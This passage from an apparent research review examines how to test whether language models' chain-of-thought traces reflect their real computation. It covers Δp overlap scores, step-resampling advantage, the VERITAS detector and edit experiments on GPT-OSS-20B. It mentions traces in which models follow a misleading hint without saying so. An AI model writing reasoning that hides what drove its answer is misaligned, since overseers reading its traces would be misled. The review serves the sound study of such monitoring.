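If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp is 0.6. A large fall is interpreted as evidence of faithfulness. Removing the same number of other active features had much less effect. Overlap between the two runs was almost useless for predicting Δp, since above-average overlap raised the chance of an above-average Δp by only about 8% in relative terms.

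The researchers compared Δp with older measures for Llama-3.1-8B on logic questions from LogiQA.

| Older measure | Rank correlation with Δp |
|---|---|
| Text edits (truncation, mistakes, paraphrase, filler) | about 0.10 |
| Making the model unlearn what a step relies on | 0.25 |
| Difference between internal circuits and written steps | 0.30 |

The text edits' ranking of a set of traces is therefore almost useless for predicting how Δp ranks them. The agreement in the last row may be even weaker than it appears, because a high score on that measure means *low* faithfulness. Unless the researchers reversed the scale first, the positive correlation means that the two measures tend to disagree. Wang, Wang and colleagues regard low correlations as expected, because each measure tests something different.

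The tests also rank whole datasets differently. For all five models tested, the average Δp was highest on easy science questions (ARC-Easy), followed by OpenbookQA, LogiQA and the GSM8K word problems. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 0.92, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.17. In Lanham and colleagues' truncation test, which used a different model, LogiQA instead scored well above ARC-Easy.

Question difficulty could explain the reversal. Δp can't exceed the probability the model gives its direct answer, so its maximum is highest on easy questions, where a truncation score's maximum is lowest. Both scores partly reflect how well the model does without a trace, but in opposite directions.

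Δp can also be high for a network that ignores its written step. Suppose a skip-step network computes 2×9−19 internally whether or not it writes 18−19. The two runs would share most of their features, and removing those features would ruin the answer, so Δp would be high. Δp shows whether a model reaches its answer in similar ways with and without a trace, which is nearly the opposite of whether it relies on the trace.

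### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures the importance of steps without editing them. At each point in a trace, the researchers have the model continue 50 times and count how many continuations reach the original answer. A step's advantage is the change in this share when the step is added:

advantage = p(same answer | text up to and including the step) − p(same answer | text before the step)

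In one geometry solution, two similar sentences both suggest looking for an error. The first had no effect on the share, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers call a step consequential if they can be 95% sure that it changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote on mathematics problems qualified. They had other language models rate the importance of each step from the text alone, and scored the ratings by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if the consequential steps are near the top of the ranking. Because 50 continuations give a noisy measurement, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6.

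The best judge without special training scored one-ninth of this ceiling on one set of problems and one-sixth on another. Training on measured advantages helped, mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. On the first set, the trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on wrong-answer solutions and 0.065 to 0.10 on right-answer ones.

GPT-4o-mini showed the reverse pattern on FaithCoT-Bench, doing better on right answers. The tasks are quite different, since FaithCoT-Bench compares ratings of whole traces with human opinions, while the other task compares ratings of steps with measured effects. Wrong solutions also often contain a point where the model suddenly states an answer, and that point is easy to recognize as decisive.

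Advantage measures how much a step changes the chance of reaching the correct answer, which can differ from how much the answer depends on that step. If a stepwise network always writes 18−19 after 2×9−19, it is certain to reach 96 both before and after the step, so the advantage is 0 even though the answer depends entirely on the step. If the network wrote 18−19 only 70% of the time and a wrong step otherwise, the same step would have an advantage of 0.3. A judge who reads 18−19 can't know which network wrote it. The paper makes a similar point about logical expressions and accepts it as a consequence of the definition. So the judges' failure shows that text is a poor guide to which steps changed the likely outcome, but it is much weaker evidence about which steps the model used.

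The same caution applies to another of the paper's conclusions. With thinking mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. The researchers infer that the model effectively solves more problems before the response begins. But a high chance of success at the first step could also mean that the model reliably works out the answer during the response.

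### Detectors trained on the labels

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) introduced VERITAS, a detector that runs a question and a finished trace through a language model and translates the activations at each layer into the words they make more likely. A simple classifier then learns which patterns of words, across layers and along the trace, go with a "faithful" label.

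The labels come from two benchmarks, FaithCoT-Bench and BonaFide. BonaFide supplied 1,016 traces in which a model had followed a misleading hint. These traces count as faithful if they acknowledge relying on the hint, and only one in eight does.

Wang, He and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a method's accuracy on faithful traces and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing would score 0.5. Across all the data, VERITAS averaged 0.75 with activations from Qwen3-4B and 0.74 with activations from Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.09 higher than the next best method in each case.

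On the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench alone, the averages were 0.72 and 0.70. Labeling a trace unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.70 on the whole benchmark, which is also the AUROC for a yes-or-no rule like this. VERITAS may therefore have learned mostly to recognize wrong answers. Testing it separately on right and wrong answers would show how much more it detects.

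A detector like this can learn systematic mistakes in its labels, while random mistakes mostly add noise. Suppose that out of 100 causally faithful traces with wrong answers, experts call 30 unfaithful because the mistakes make the reasoning look disconnected. A detector that learns this habit will flag similar traces, and those flags will be scored as correct if the same experts labeled the test set. The experts who labeled FaithCoT-Bench agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could still share a bias. VERITAS also kept 88% to 90% of its performance when trained on one part of the benchmark and tested on another, but this doesn't rule out a shared bias either, since all the parts went through the same labeling process.

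The BonaFide labels have a different weakness. They record whether the text states that the model used the hint, so a detector can succeed by recognizing such statements. The labels also rely on the disputed assumption that a trace is unfaithful if it leaves out an influence.

Finally, VERITAS mostly uses activations from a different model than the one that wrote the reasoning. The FaithCoT-Bench traces come from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while VERITAS uses the activations of Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B as it processes the finished text. Qwen3-4B wrote none of those traces. The detector may still be useful for sorting traces, but it can't show what GPT-4o-mini, for example, computed while writing.

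### Can the edit itself change how the model works?

Human labels and trained detectors don't seem reliable enough to replace interventions. But edit tests have a deeper problem, because they assume that a model works the same way after an edit as before it. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) presents evidence that this assumption can be false.

They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 111+435, the main part of the trace is

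111+400 = 511, 511+30 = 541, 541+5 = 546

The researchers changed the second 511 to 611 and checked what the model wrote after "611+30 =". A model that uses the edited number should write 641. GPT-OSS followed the edited number in only 21.1% of 256 such problems and mostly wrote the original result. The usual conclusion would be that this step has little influence.

They then repeated the test while forcing the model to use attention patterns recorded on other, unedited problems, and it followed the edited number 73.3% of the time. With attention patterns from edited problems, the rate was 14.7%, so imposing a pattern from another problem does not by itself explain the rise. The model seems to normally use the written number, but to rely on other information when something is wrong with that number.

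A further experiment supports this. When the researchers swapped in activations for the changed number at a single layer, the model mostly used that number if the layer was between 5 and 19, but not if it was earlier or later. They suggest that the early layers check the text and that the model doesn't detect a change made after that check.

#### What sets off the change

In an appendix to the paper, the researchers narrow down what the model reacts to. The trace contains 511 twice, and they edited each copy separately and then both together.

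| Edited | Model follows the edit |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

With both copies edited, the trace contains the false sum 111+400 = 611. The model followed this false value every time, even though it could have worked out the right one from the prompt. The trigger therefore seems to be the disagreement between the two copies, not the arithmetic error. Similarly, the model changed its final answer only if both statements of the sum near the end of the trace changed.

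The evidence is limited to one simple task, and the researchers chose a step where the effect was especially clear. At another step, imposing normal attention patterns made the model follow the edit less often, possibly because patterns from other problems disrupt the computation. Kang, Musker and colleagues also tried removing a direction associated with doubt from the activations. The model then followed the edit 56.6% of the time, up from 21.1%, but they consider the result inconclusive because activations for edited numbers did not generally show more of this "doubt" than those for unedited ones.

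#### The objection applied to 2×9−19

A network could compute 2×9 internally and compare the product with the written step. If they match, it subtracts 19 from the written 18. If they don't, it works from the prompt instead. This network uses its written step on every correct chain, but when we replace 18 with 40, it answers 96, as a skip-step network would. An edit test can't distinguish the two networks because it uses only altered steps, and both networks ignore those.

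In normal use, a capable model seldom produces an inconsistent chain, such as one where it writes 511 and then copies it as 611. Editing a chain to introduce such an error may therefore reveal how the model treats contradictions, but little about how it reasons when there are none.

### How far does the objection go?

The possibility of a fallback weakens negative results most. If the answer stays at 96 after researchers change the step, the network may ignore the step, or it may have a fallback. If the answer changes to 21, the network must be able to calculate from the step, and it did so despite the contradiction. Even this doesn't quite prove that the network normally uses the step, since Kang, Musker and colleagues cite work in which changes to activations switched on a usually dormant pathway. That risk seems smaller when researchers edit only the text and the model gives exactly the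 answer the new number implies.

Researchers can also design less disruptive tests. Changing every copy of a number avoids the mismatch that GPT-OSS reacted to, and the resampling method doesn't edit the trace at all. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* applied resampling to 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue in the prompt that suggested a verdict. The share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. The cue apparently settled most answers before the reasoning began. The model may still have used its steps, because a step can have zero advantage even when the model uses it.

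Whether a fallback counts as unfaithful depends on what the reader wants to learn from the trace. A network with a fallback fails Wang, Alazali and Zhong's stricter definition, which also covers steps that don't fit the prompt. That definition is the right standard for judging whether an error in a trace will reach the answer. Someone reading an ordinary trace as a record of the computation needs to know what the network does when the trace has no errors.

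#### What training from scratch can settle

Nobody knows how many contradictions a pretrained model's training text contained or what the model learned to do about them. Kang, Musker and colleagues point out that people make small errors in their writing, so a model trained to predict human text has to learn to cope with them. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers set the number of contradictions themselves.

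Training on error-free chains does not reward a fallback, and the networks trained this way followed a replaced step almost every time. The objection is therefore weak here, and the result is good evidence that these networks also use the step on ordinary chains.

The network trained with ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.1 saw contradictions during training, so its near-uniform output and its later switch to the prompt are learned responses, not side effects of an unusual test. But its final behavior, answering 96 after 40−19, could mean either that it always works from the prompt or that it uses the step unless it finds a mismatch.

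Brown's method could help decide whether the network reads its intermediate step on consistent chains. One would run the network on 2×9−19 → 40−19 → while imposing the attention patterns it uses on consistent chains. If the answer changed from 96 to 21, that would mean the network normally reads the step, and "skip-step" would describe only its response to contradictions. If the answer stayed at 96, the network probably ignores the step on consistent chains too.
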